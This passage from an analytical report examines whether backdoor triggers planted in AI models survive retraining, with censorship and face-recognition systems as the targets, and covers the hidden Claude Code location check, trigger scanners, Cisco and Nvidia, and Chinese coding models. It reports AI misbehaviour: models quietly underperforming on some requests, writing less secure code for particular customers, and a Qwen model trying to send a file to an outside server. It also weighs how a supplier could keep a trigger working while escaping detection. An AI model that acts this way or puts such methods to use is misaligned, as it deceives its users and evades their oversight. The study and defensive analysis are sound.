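Some triggers have survived much better. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in models that used software tools for customer service or browsed websites, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The triggers still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service agents and every time in the web agents. In a separate test, three rounds of reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 35% to 45%, while the trigger kept working about 99.7% of the time.

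These triggers were planted more strongly. The hidden behaviour appeared in half of the training examples used to plant it in the customer-service test, and in a quarter of those in the web test. Zhan and colleagues also found that initial strength mattered when they compared 7B models that had learned the trigger more or less firmly. After the same fine-tuning, the weakest trigger still worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%.

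The retraining in *Malice in Agentland* may also have been easier for a trigger to survive than it looks. In the customer-service test, the adopter retrained on up to 5,000 examples, but only 70 came from the airline work on which the researchers tested the model. In the web test, the adopter used the same data source as the supplier, minus the malicious examples. Boisvert and colleagues consider this a strong defence because it shows the model the correct behaviour in familiar situations. But in Zhan's experiment, overlapping data made the trigger more persistent, so familiar data may be less effective than new data at removing a trigger.

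Some of the gap may come from how the researchers counted successes. Zhan's team scored a single response to each prompt. Boisvert's team counted a success if the agent performed the malicious action at any point in a task, which can take many steps. If an agent meets the trigger several times, a modest chance each time can add up to a high rate for the whole task.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a defence called Watch the Weights, which examines how fine-tuning has changed a model and flags tasks on which the model's internal activity looks unusual. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so it could not distinguish attacks from normal work on the web. The method needs samples of normal work for comparison, and the samples available were too unlike the real tasks. A censor with an archive of millions of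 ordinary posts might calibrate it better.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reveal its hidden instructions when the input passed a certain length. They planted this trigger using programming examples. After they retrained the model to sort news articles, the trigger's success rate fell to about 40%. The retrained model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so an adopter who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

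A defender who suspects a trigger can do more than ordinary retraining. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, simulated a defender who doesn't know the original trigger and trains in a second one of its own, hoping to overwrite the first. The second trigger took hold in 100 cases, with four kinds of result for the original:

| What happened to the original trigger | Cases |
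|---|---|
| Erasure: it stopped working | 56 |
| Partial survival: it still worked occasionally | 10 |
| Persistence: it clearly still worked | 15 |
| Rerouting: the model recognised it but no longer carried out the original behaviour | 19 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defender's chosen behaviour at least half the time. If the defender had chosen an alarm as that behaviour, a supplier who used the original trigger might set off the alarm.

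The defender then trained away the second trigger, which also removed almost all the original triggers that had survived. These figures don't estimate the effect of ordinary retraining, because the procedure requires an adopter who suspects a backdoor and is willing to work at removing it. Huang and colleagues also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

Triggers that work equally well at first can differ greatly in how long they survive retraining. Huang's team took five of their most durable triggers and implanted them again using examples written by a different AI model. The new versions also worked every time at first, but later training erased four of the five. The originals had kept success rates of 54% to 77% through the same training. Five cases aren't many, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025)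 reports a similar result for a trigger planted in a 6.9-billion-parameter model in three slightly different ways. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first, but further training on clean data weakened them at different rates, and one that weakened faster than another early on was later the stronger of the two.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest persistence. Ordinary triggers lost 50–70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of retraining, while a specially prepared one kept more than 99%. But when Zhan and colleagues adapted that preparation to their coding agents, the trigger worked only 52% of the time after fine-tuning, against 40% for an ordinary trigger in the same test. A supplier therefore can't assume that a method that helps a trigger survive retraining in one application will work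 as well in another.

### At least one success, or ten out of ten

Suppose a trigger has survived retraining with a 20% chance of working on each input, as in Zhan's 7B model, and somebody tries it ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89*

or 89%. The chance that all ten work is

*0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001*

or about one in ten million. The same worn-down trigger is therefore quite good for one purpose and useless for another.

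| Success rate per input | At least one of ten works | All ten work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (7B model after more training on new data) | 18% | practically never |
| 20% (7B model, ordinary trigger) | 89% | 1 in 10 million |
| 40% (length trigger after retraining) | 99% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 76% (7B model, prepared trigger) | almost certain | 6% |

Selective blindness that protects a person usually has to work at every camera, since one match is enough to identify her. Even the prepared trigger would give her only a 6% chance of passing ten cameras unmatched, so a trigger that has lost a quarter of its effect is already close to useless for hiding people.

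Supporters who post ten versions of a notice need only one to get past the censors, because that one can spread. But the classifier would catch eight of the ten on average, leaving the censors with eight deleted posts that contain the same odd phrase.

A timed failure also needs the trigger to work only once if a single activation can stop the whole system, for instance by making an AI agent halt the queue of deletions. If the classifier judges every post separately, the trigger has to work on nearly every input to cause a general breakdown. The imaginary platform in the previous section removed 9,000 banned posts an hour. With a date trigger that worked on 20% of them, it would still remove 7,200. The drop would set off an automatic alarm, but most banned posts would still come down.

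The attempts, like camera frames of the same face, may not be independent. A classifier will often give identical posts the same verdict, so ten exact copies may count as only one attempt. Similar inputs therefore hurt someone who needs only one success, whose chance probably lies between 20% and 89%, and help someone who needs all ten, whose chance probably lies between one in ten million and 20%.

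### From coding agents to cameras and censors

A police force that buys finished face-recognition software may never retrain it. Adding someone to a watchlist only requires storing the list of numbers that describes her face, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A trigger in such a product could last until the next update. The experiments on retraining don't cover this case, although it is the most encouraging one for a supplier.

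If the police do retrain the model on local faces, an ordinary trigger may disappear quickly. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports a test of a trigger that made a face-recognition model mistake people for one particular person. Fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success rate from 83% to 3%. The model was tiny compared with language models, with about 24 million parameters, and the data included only 14 photographs of each of 500 people. The paper suggests that this made the model unusually prone to forgetting. A commercial system trained on millions of faces might retain a trigger for longer.

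Censors are more likely to retrain. A general-purpose language model isn't built to identify the posts a particular government wants deleted, so the adopter has to train it to do so, and retrain it when slang and taboos change. In the closest experiment, a small one by Cui and colleagues, a model classified short texts as positive or negative. One round of retraining on clean examples of the same task reduced an ordinary trigger's success rate from 100% to 70%. Deciding whether to delete a post is a similar task, but a real censor would probably retrain the model many times.

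The supplier of a general-purpose model also has to choose the hidden behaviour before the adopter has decided what task the model will do. One censor might train the model to answer "keep" or "delete", and another to give a risk score from 0 to 100. A trigger that produces the word "harmless" may have no effect on a system that expects a number. This problem did not arise in the coding experiments because the simulated supplier knew what form the agent's commands would take.

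Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from English text, code or simulated web tasks. A censor in Tehran would retrain in Persian, and nobody has shown whether that would weaken a trigger faster or leave it mostly intact. Most of the models tested had between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger. Size doesn't seem to reliably predict how well a trigger survives. Hubinger's team found that backdoors lasted best in their largest models, but in Zhan's experiment the 7B model kept more of an ordinary trigger than the 30B model did.

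The retraining in these experiments was also short. Zhan's simulated adopter went through its 5,000 sessions about five times, whereas a national platform could use millions of labelled posts. An ordinary trigger in a heavily retrained censorship model would probably work between a few per cent and 40% of the time. It might still work almost perfectly if the adopter retrained lightly or not at all, and the supplier often can't tell which case applies.

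### A trigger the supplier can't test

The supplier can test a trigger as often as it likes before release, but once an open-weight model is released, the supplier doesn't know what data the adopter has added, how long the adopter has trained the model, or whether it still uses the model. Both Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues assume that the supplier has no access to the adopter's training data. Boisvert and colleagues note that retraining data and schedules may be unknown and may differ between adopters.

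The supplier could retrain its own copies of the model and test whether the trigger still works. This would help most if the supplier could guess the adopter's data. The experiments suggest that a wrong guess could mislead it, since when Zhan's team divided the sessions differently, the result rose from 20% to 40% for the 7B model and from 8% to 49% for the 3B model. The supplier might also find the same model on a public cloud, as businesses can find Qwen on Yandex's platform in Russia. But a test there would only show how that copy behaves, and a police force might have retrained its own copy quite differently.

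Someone who tests a trigger by walking past a police camera can't see whether the system matched her face. If no officer stops her, the trigger may have worked, or the officer may have been busy. The test is also dangerous, because it is only informative if she is on the watchlist.

Censorship is easier to test because its results are public. The supplier could have someone post a mildly forbidden text with the trigger phrase, post a similar text without it, and see which one stayed up. It would need several pairs to rule out chance, and every failed attempt would leave the phrase in the censors' records. The supplier couldn't test a date trigger this way, because an outsider can't change the date on the adopter's servers. It would have to wait until the date arrived to learn whether the trigger still worked.

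A supplier planning to disable censorship during an election can't be sure the trigger will still work. If the supplier tells an opposition group to publish at eight o'clock, when the censorship should already have failed, but retraining has erased the trigger, the group's members could be arrested. A cautious supplier might therefore tell nobody, but then nobody would be ready to take advantage if the trigger worked.

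### Copying, merging and replacing the model

An adopter can also get rid of a trigger by distilling the old model into a new one. If the trigger never appears in the training examples, the new model has little chance to learn the hidden behaviour. The owl experiment described earlier shows that this isn't guaranteed to work, although the preference passed on only when both models started from the same base model. *From Detection to Correction* lists distillation and retraining among the remedies for backdoors in face recognition, but warns that they take a lot of computing power in large systems. A police force would probably need a reason to suspect a backdoor before paying for that.

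In merging, the adopter combines the weights of two models. Huang and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers mixed clean weights into a suspect language model to weaken its backdoor. The adopter needs a clean model with a compatible design, which is difficult to find. If every available version comes from the same supplier, the adopter may be mixing one compromised model with another.

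Replacing the model with one from a different developer removes the trigger most reliably, unless the new model is built on the old one. Adopters have frequent reasons to switch because developers release new models often. Alibaba released the family that includes the 3B and 7B models in Zhan's experiment in 2024, and its successor, which includes the 30B model, in 2025. A business that always wants the best coding model might keep one for about a year. If the adopter stays with the same supplier, the supplier can plant a new trigger in each model, but the adopter also gets another chance to find one each time.

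Police systems may change much more slowly, especially where the licence never expires, as with some of Iran's FindFace licences, or where sanctions make a replacement hard to buy. A trigger would probably last longest in a system that the police bought as a finished product and have hardly changed since.

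## How a hidden check for Chinese users in Claude Code was found

A trigger that survives retraining is useful only while it stays secret. The closest public case of a supplier trying to keep such a secret involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For about three months in 2026, it secretly marked some requests that seemed to come from China, until users found the code that did this.

### What the tool checked and sent

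Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Each request includes a system prompt, which is background text that the user doesn't normally see. One line of this prompt gives the date. The pseudonymous developer Thereallo took apart version 2.1.196 of Claude Code and found that it could hide information in that line (*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, 2026).

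The check ran only if the user had set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's, such as a company gateway or a reseller. It then tested whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. It also compared the address with a long list of domains, including those of Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba and those of many resellers. Finally, it searched the address for eleven keywords, mostly the names of Chinese AI developers and their services.

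Claude Code recorded the three yes-or-no results in punctuation. A Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes, and the other two results determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes appeared in the word "Today's".

Anthropic probably disguised the check so that resellers would not remove it. A reseller relays its customers' requests, so Anthropic sees the reseller's connection and not the customer's. The reseller could strip out an openly labelled field, but it would probably pass on the wording of the prompt unchanged. Thereallo thinks Anthropic should have used an open, documented field anyway, because a serious adversary could defeat the hidden one by changing the time zone or the address. In Thereallo's view, the check mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups.

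The check was also a poor test of who was Chinese. A programmer in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic's address would have sent the ordinary date, while an American visiting Shanghai would have sent the date with slashes if her laptop had switched to local time and she worked through her employer's gateway.

### An accidental discovery

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the discovery to a Reddit user called LegitMichel777. He had noticed that Claude Code disabled its remote-control feature when he connected through a proxy server. He took the program apart and unexpectedly found the hidden check, according to the technology site KOCPC, which cites Cybernews. A report on the code-sharing site GitHub then confirmed the mechanism in three versions, according to *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026). Thereallo's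 analysis followed on 30 June.

LegitMichel777 traced the check back to version 2.1.91, which Anthropic had released on 2 April without mentioning it in the release notes. Anthropic had also scrambled the lists of domains and keywords, so a simple text search wouldn't find them. The check stayed secret for about 89 days and up to 106 numbered versions, although every user had the code on their own computer. Anyone with the right skills could have found it in April, but apparently nobody had a reason to look.

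### How Anthropic, Alibaba and Beijing described it

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the check on X. He called it an experiment, launched in March to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and rivals from copying Claude through distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the check in the next day's release.

Resellers and copying were real concerns for Anthropic. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes a black market that resells access to Western models in China. Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba did not comment. Anthropic's own figures help explain why it added the check, but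 they are a weaker justification for hiding it.

On 2 July, Alibaba told its staff that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and that they could not use it at work from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the internal notice, which the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post had seen. Alibaba also makes a competing programming tool, Qoder, and Bork reports that the company told employees to switch to it. So Alibaba had a security reason for the ban, but it also had a commercial reason and a quarrel with Anthropic.

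China's industry ministry issued its warning on 8 July through the National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform it runs. The ministry alleged that a built-in monitoring mechanism in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* quotes the platform as calling this "a severe threat".

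The part about location is broadly right, since the time zone and the address give clues to it. The part about identity is less clear. The ministry may have meant the user's email address. The code that Thereallo published shows that the same block of background text could include it, but it wasn't part of the hidden check.

Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reports that the ministry advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the hidden code. The advice to upgrade is a little odd, because China had never approved Anthropic's services for public use, as Raffaele Huang notes in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code, according to Chow (2026) in *Anthropic hits back after China warns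 of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. That reply doesn't explain why the company hid the check from everyone else, though it may be a good answer to a complaint about lost access.

### What outsiders could verify

Several people independently found the check in the program, and Anthropic admitted it was there. The stronger accusations have much less support. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) reported in mid-July that no public independent audit had shown that the check allowed remote control or code theft. Thereallo, who sharply criticised the secrecy, called the check "not a malicious feature".

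Antiy, a Chinese cybersecurity company, examined the program and reached a similar conclusion. In *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, it rejects the label "spyware" for lack of evidence and prefers "backdoor risk". Antiy says it writes from the perspective of China's national security interests, so its refusal to call the program spyware is fairly strong evidence against that label.

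Antiy could not determine what Anthropic's servers did with the marks. The servers might have used them to help block accounts or to send some users to a weaker model, or might not have used them at all. Since the marks were part of the text that Claude received, a particular apostrophe could in principle have acted as a trigger for the model, but there is no evidence that it did.

Antiy compares the check with the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but goes too far in claiming that Anthropic reused the experiment's logic in its product. Claude Code changed how it wrote the date, and nobody has shown that Claude then behaved differently. Antiy later concedes that the experiment and the incident don't prove anything about each other.

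The dispute had widened by September. Anthropic now accused Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, up from its earlier figure, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*. On 19 September, a social-media account affiliated with Chinese state television accused Anthropic of putting users' data at risk by letting itself share information with US intelligence agencies. The Straits Times' *China state TV affiliate flags Anthropic data and privacy risks* lists complaints about privacy policies and job advertisements but doesn't mention the hidden check.

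### How far the case resembles a planted trigger

The check was in ordinary software, whereas a planted trigger would be in a model's weights. No state is known to have ordered the check. It was meant to identify users and did not make their work fail. Anthropic had forbidden the people it targeted to use the product, while a government that adopts an open-weight model normally has permission to use it.

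A separate Anthropic policy came closer to sabotage. In June 2026, the company disclosed in a technical document that its Fable and Mythos models would detect requests about developing advanced language models and become less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes the outcry that followed and quotes Anthropic's apology and its promise to make the restriction visible. The policy depended on the type of work, not the user's country, and outsiders learned of it from Anthropic's own document.

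Parts of this case also apply to a planted trigger. Claude Code treated people differently according to their location and company ties, rough substitutes for nationality, and the check stayed secret for only three months. Alibaba reacted within two days of Thereallo's analysis, and the ministry within eight. Both called the mechanism a "backdoor", though as far as anyone has shown, it only changed punctuation. A government that found a trigger in its censorship system would have much better grounds for using that word.

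### Five ways to find a trigger in a model's weights

A trigger in weights should be harder to find, because there are no instructions to read. Someone could discover it by chance. Suppose a trigger phrase turns up accidentally in one input in a billion, and users give copies of the model 100 million inputs a day. Somebody would then set it off about every ten days. But if the only result is that a classifier passes a post it should have deleted, almost everyone will take it for an ordinary mistake. If one accident in a thousand led to a successful investigation, discovery would take about 27 years on average. An accident with a date trigger would be much more obvious, for instance if an engineer set a test server's clock forward and the whole system failed.

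Comparing a suspect version with a clean one works well for ordinary software. An investigator can compare versions 2.1.90 and 2.1.91 of Claude Code to see what changed. The method is harder to use on a language model, because two releases may differ in billions of numbers, most of which changed for innocent reasons, and there may be no clean release to compare against.

An adopter can instead compare the answers of two models from different suppliers. If the models disagree on 2% of a million posts, the adopter has 20,000 disagreements to examine. The trigger will be among them only if one of the posts happens to contain it.

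Automated scanners look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself, so nobody needs to have triggered it first.

The supplier's own staff could also reveal the secret. If 30 people know about the trigger and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it comes out within five years is *1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰*, or about 78%. With only five people, it is about 22%. The 1% is invented, but the risk clearly grows with the number of people who know. Leaks can also be accidental. In March 2026, according to Amplifying, outsiders extracted Claude Code's full source code from files that Anthropic had made public. Amplifying then searched the code for companies that received special treatment. The hidden check wasn't discovered through that leak, however.

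Finally, the adopter can look for the trigger after the supplier has used it, which is much easier than searching beforehand. Suppose a forbidden notice of 1,000 words has passed the classifier. Engineers can paste each half of it into a text that the classifier normally deletes and see which half makes the text pass. If they keep halving the part that works, about eight rounds will reduce it to roughly four words. If they suspect a date trigger, they can set a test server's clock back and see whether the failure stops.

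They can then repeat the test on a fresh copy of the supplier's public release. If that copy fails in the same way, the trigger was there before the adopter received the model. The supplier could still blame an outsider for poisoning its training data, so the test shows more about where the trigger came from than about who wanted it there. Beijing reacted quickly to the much milder case, so a government under attack may not wait for further proof.

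### What scanners can detect

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and other Microsoft researchers, describes one of the more promising scanners. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests whether recurring fragments make the model's output unusually predictable and distort its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

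In tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on clean models, but only 13 were tested. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, the scanner would still have a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of passing all 13. A government that scanned 200 clean models at that rate would get about 20 false alarms. It could probably dismiss most of them quickly, because the scanner outputs a possible trigger that engineers can test.

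This is much better than the defence tested in *Malice in Agentland*, which flagged nearly all harmless tasks. But a fixed response is easier to detect than many of the failures a supplier might want. The scanner looks for suspicious text, so it would probably miss the trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, which depended only on input length. It is also designed for language models, so it wouldn't help with a face-recognition system. For those systems, Raj, Pal and Arora's search for triggers that people wear is closer to what the police would need.

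A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a well-resourced supplier's model has no backdoor, because the supplier can read the same research before releasing it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

### Old copies as evidence

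Anthropic could remove the check from new versions of Claude Code, but not from copies that people already had. Thereallo's copy carried Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June, so the company would have struggled to deny that it was genuine.

The same is true of open-weight models, except that many more people may keep copies. A supplier can delete its download page but not the files on other people's computers. Investigators can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If the supplier published the same fingerprint at release, it can't plausibly claim that somebody tampered with the file afterwards.

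These copies let investigators apply new methods to old models. A supplier can test its trigger against the scanners of 2026, but not those of 2031. If somebody has a 5% chance of finding the trigger each year, the chance of discovery is about 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. Most adopters will have retrained or replaced the model long before then. The supplier could therefore face the consequences of exposure years after the trigger stopped being useful, even if it never used it.

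A supplier that hosts its model faces less risk from old evidence, because it can withdraw the model and leave outsiders with nothing to examine. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's servers either, so nobody outside the company can say what they did with the altered dates. A finished face-recognition product falls in between, since only the customers have copies. But one of those customers is the police force the trigger was meant to work against, which has good reason to keep its copy after an unexplained failure.

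## What tampering or suspicion costs an exporter: Cisco, Nvidia and Chinese coding models

Alibaba banned Claude Code at work within days of learning about its hidden check, but Anthropic had never authorised sales in China, so the ban is poor evidence about lost exports. Cisco is a better case because the US government tampered with its equipment. Nvidia and the developers of Chinese coding models have faced suspicion without proof of tampering.

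### Cisco's altered routers

Cisco is an American company that makes routers and switches, the machines that direct traffic through computer networks. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a photograph from Edward Snowden's leaked documents that showed National Security Agency (NSA) staff opening a Cisco box. According to an NSA document from 2010, the agency intercepted equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed hidden implants and sent the packages on.

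Cisco said it had not helped. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to protest that such operations destroyed customers' trust, and asked for new rules of conduct. In 2015, a Cisco security executive said the company would ship equipment to decoy addresses for its most worried customers, so that an interceptor wouldn't know who it was for. This only works against tampering in transit, so it wouldn't reassure anyone who suspected the manufacturer.

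Cisco's sales had started to suffer before the photograph appeared. In November 2013, five months after Snowden's first disclosures, it reported that orders from emerging markets had fallen 12% in a year, including drops of 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Cisco's managers said the spying scandal was making Chinese customers hesitate, but also blamed weak economies. Customers knew by then that the NSA spied on a huge scale, but hadn't yet seen pictures of an altered router. The fall in orders is therefore evidence about the effect of general suspicion of American suppliers, and only indirectly about the effect of proven tampering.

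Government purchasing is a clearer sign. Reuters reported in February 2015 that China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Apple had disappeared from the list too, and the number of approved foreign technology brands had fallen by a third. Either suspicion of one American firm had spread to others, or Beijing was using the scandal to favour Chinese firms, as it already wanted to.

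It's hard to separate these causes. IBM's revenue in China fell 22% in the third quarter of 2013, and IBM blamed delays connected with the Chinese government's economic plans. The best-known estimate of the scandal's cost came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which predicted in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. But it got those figures by assuming that the companies would lose 10% or 20% of their foreign market. A convincing estimate would compare American suppliers with European ones selling similar products in the same countries, before and after the disclosures.

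The damage to Cisco as a whole didn't last long. Its annual revenue fell from $48.6 billion in the 2013 financial year to $47.1 billion in 2014, then rose to $49.2 billion in 2015. Even if the scandal caused the entire fall, which is unlikely, it cost Cisco about 3% of one year's revenue. The loss of Chinese government customers was more serious because it was much harder to reverse.

### Nvidia and the H20 chip

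Nvidia designed the H20, a deliberately weakened AI chip, to comply with US limits on exports to China. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July, US officials said they would grant licences. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip.

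The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and to claims by American AI experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, publicly argued against kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. He said that a hidden control helps hackers, because anyone who finds it can use it. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

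Reber's argument applies equally to a trigger in an AI model, since a third state that discovered it could blind the same cameras. He also had a commercial reason to make that argument, because Nvidia was trying both to reassure Chinese customers and to stop Congress from requiring tracking features.

Chinese suspicion had some basis. In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling to China. The report doesn't show that anyone altered the chips or that Nvidia was involved, but it indicates that US authorities still intercepted exports after the Cisco case.

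The timing of Nvidia's sales helps to separate the effect of the accusation from that of US export controls. Nvidia sold no H20 chips to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025. The summons came four days later, so it can't have caused the lack of sales. Nvidia had expected the licence rule to cost it about $8 billion in H20 sales that quarter. In the next quarter, when Washington had started to grant licences, H20 sales were only about $50 million.

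The accusation may partly explain that second failure, but other factors could too. Chinese officials were promoting domestic alternatives, particularly Huawei's, and discouraging companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported that the officials had also taken offence at US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. If Beijing had already decided to replace American chips, the backdoor allegation gave it a respectable reason but probably changed few decisions. Nvidia's total revenue still grew 62% that quarter, to $57 billion.

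China has since raised similar concerns about American AI models. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, the Ministry of State Security warned people who buy access to American models through resellers about weak encryption, stored data and possible backdoors. The warning also steers them towards Chinese models.

### Coding models that treat customers differently

The evidence against Chinese coding models comes from experiments, so outsiders can examine it. Researchers ask a model to write the same program several times, changing only the description of the customer.

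*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 that combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran each combination five times. DeepSeek wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe a customer. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, or 68 of 250 answers, about 20 more than at the 19% rate. With so many descriptions, the biggest gaps will be partly luck, but CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned Falun Gong movement made the code significantly less secure.

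CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer.

In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) reports that the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was about 130% higher when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18%, meaning its code became more secure.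 Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, so a Chinese origin doesn't by itself make a model's code less secure.

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately. Its sample is also smaller than the headline number suggests. According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the full experiment had 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused many requests. Five models, eight tasks, 27 customer descriptions and two languages make 2,160 combinations, with an average of less than one scored run each. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so other combinations must have had few scored runs or none.

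The company's own figures also don't fit the appendix's claim that every Chinese developer's model refused politically sensitive tasks about China "in all cases" while accepting matching tasks about Russia. The average refusal rate on the China tasks was 8% for DeepSeek, 32% for Kimi, 54% for Qwen3-Coder and 80% for MiniMax. All four rates were higher than Claude's 2%, though the difference was small for DeepSeek.

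In October 2026, the AI-security company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder again and found vulnerabilities in 70% of the applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one, according to iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Hirundo's own summary leads with the relative difference of 19% rather than the gap of 11 percentage points. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, adds that applications written for a Hong Kong democracy group exposed users' private data to one another 28% more often. The American contractor still got less secure code when the prompt asked for secure code.

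Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The gaps disappeared, and the altered model built working applications as often as the original on ten other tasks. This supports CrowdStrike's guess that the weaker code is a side effect of political training. It also means customers who learn of such a problem may be able to keep using a repaired version, which would reduce the exporter's loss.

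| Tester | What it sells | Customers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity software | System in Tibet, no customer named | 27.2% vulnerable against 19% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Booz Allen | AI evaluation and government technology work | US government agency, neutral user | Vulnerability score about 130% higher (Qwen3-Coder) |
| Hirundo | Altered versions of AI models | US defence contractor, Chinese defence contractor | 70% vulnerable against 59% (Qwen3-Coder) |

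All three companies could gain business from worried customers. That doesn't make their measurements wrong, and two of them openly decline to allege sabotage. But the results depend heavily on the comparison and the scoring. The figures for the same family of models were 130% and 19%, and a buyer could draw very different conclusions depending on which one they saw.

A deliberately planted trigger would probably look different. In the retraining experiments described earlier, new triggers often worked on every input, whereas Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable code for most Chinese customers too. But a small statistical disadvantage is easier to deny than a reliable one, and Conti recommended small distortions for that reason. The tests therefore can't show whether the disadvantage was intentional.

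Other evidence suggests that a model's general quality matters more than its country. Veracode (2026), which sells tools for finding flaws in software, ranked 18 models by how often their code passed security tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol led with 73%. Alibaba's best model passed 68%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came last with 44%, so a buyer who switched from Alibaba to an American supplier could get less secure code. Veracode's published ranking doesn't compare results for different customers, so it can't rule out the effect that Booz Allen and Hirundo measured.

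Suspicion can also grow from very rare events. In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, reported that a new Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Cohere couldn't tell whether anyone intended it. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that other researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model in practice environments that stored files on its own cloud. Even so, the story received worldwide coverage, days after the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

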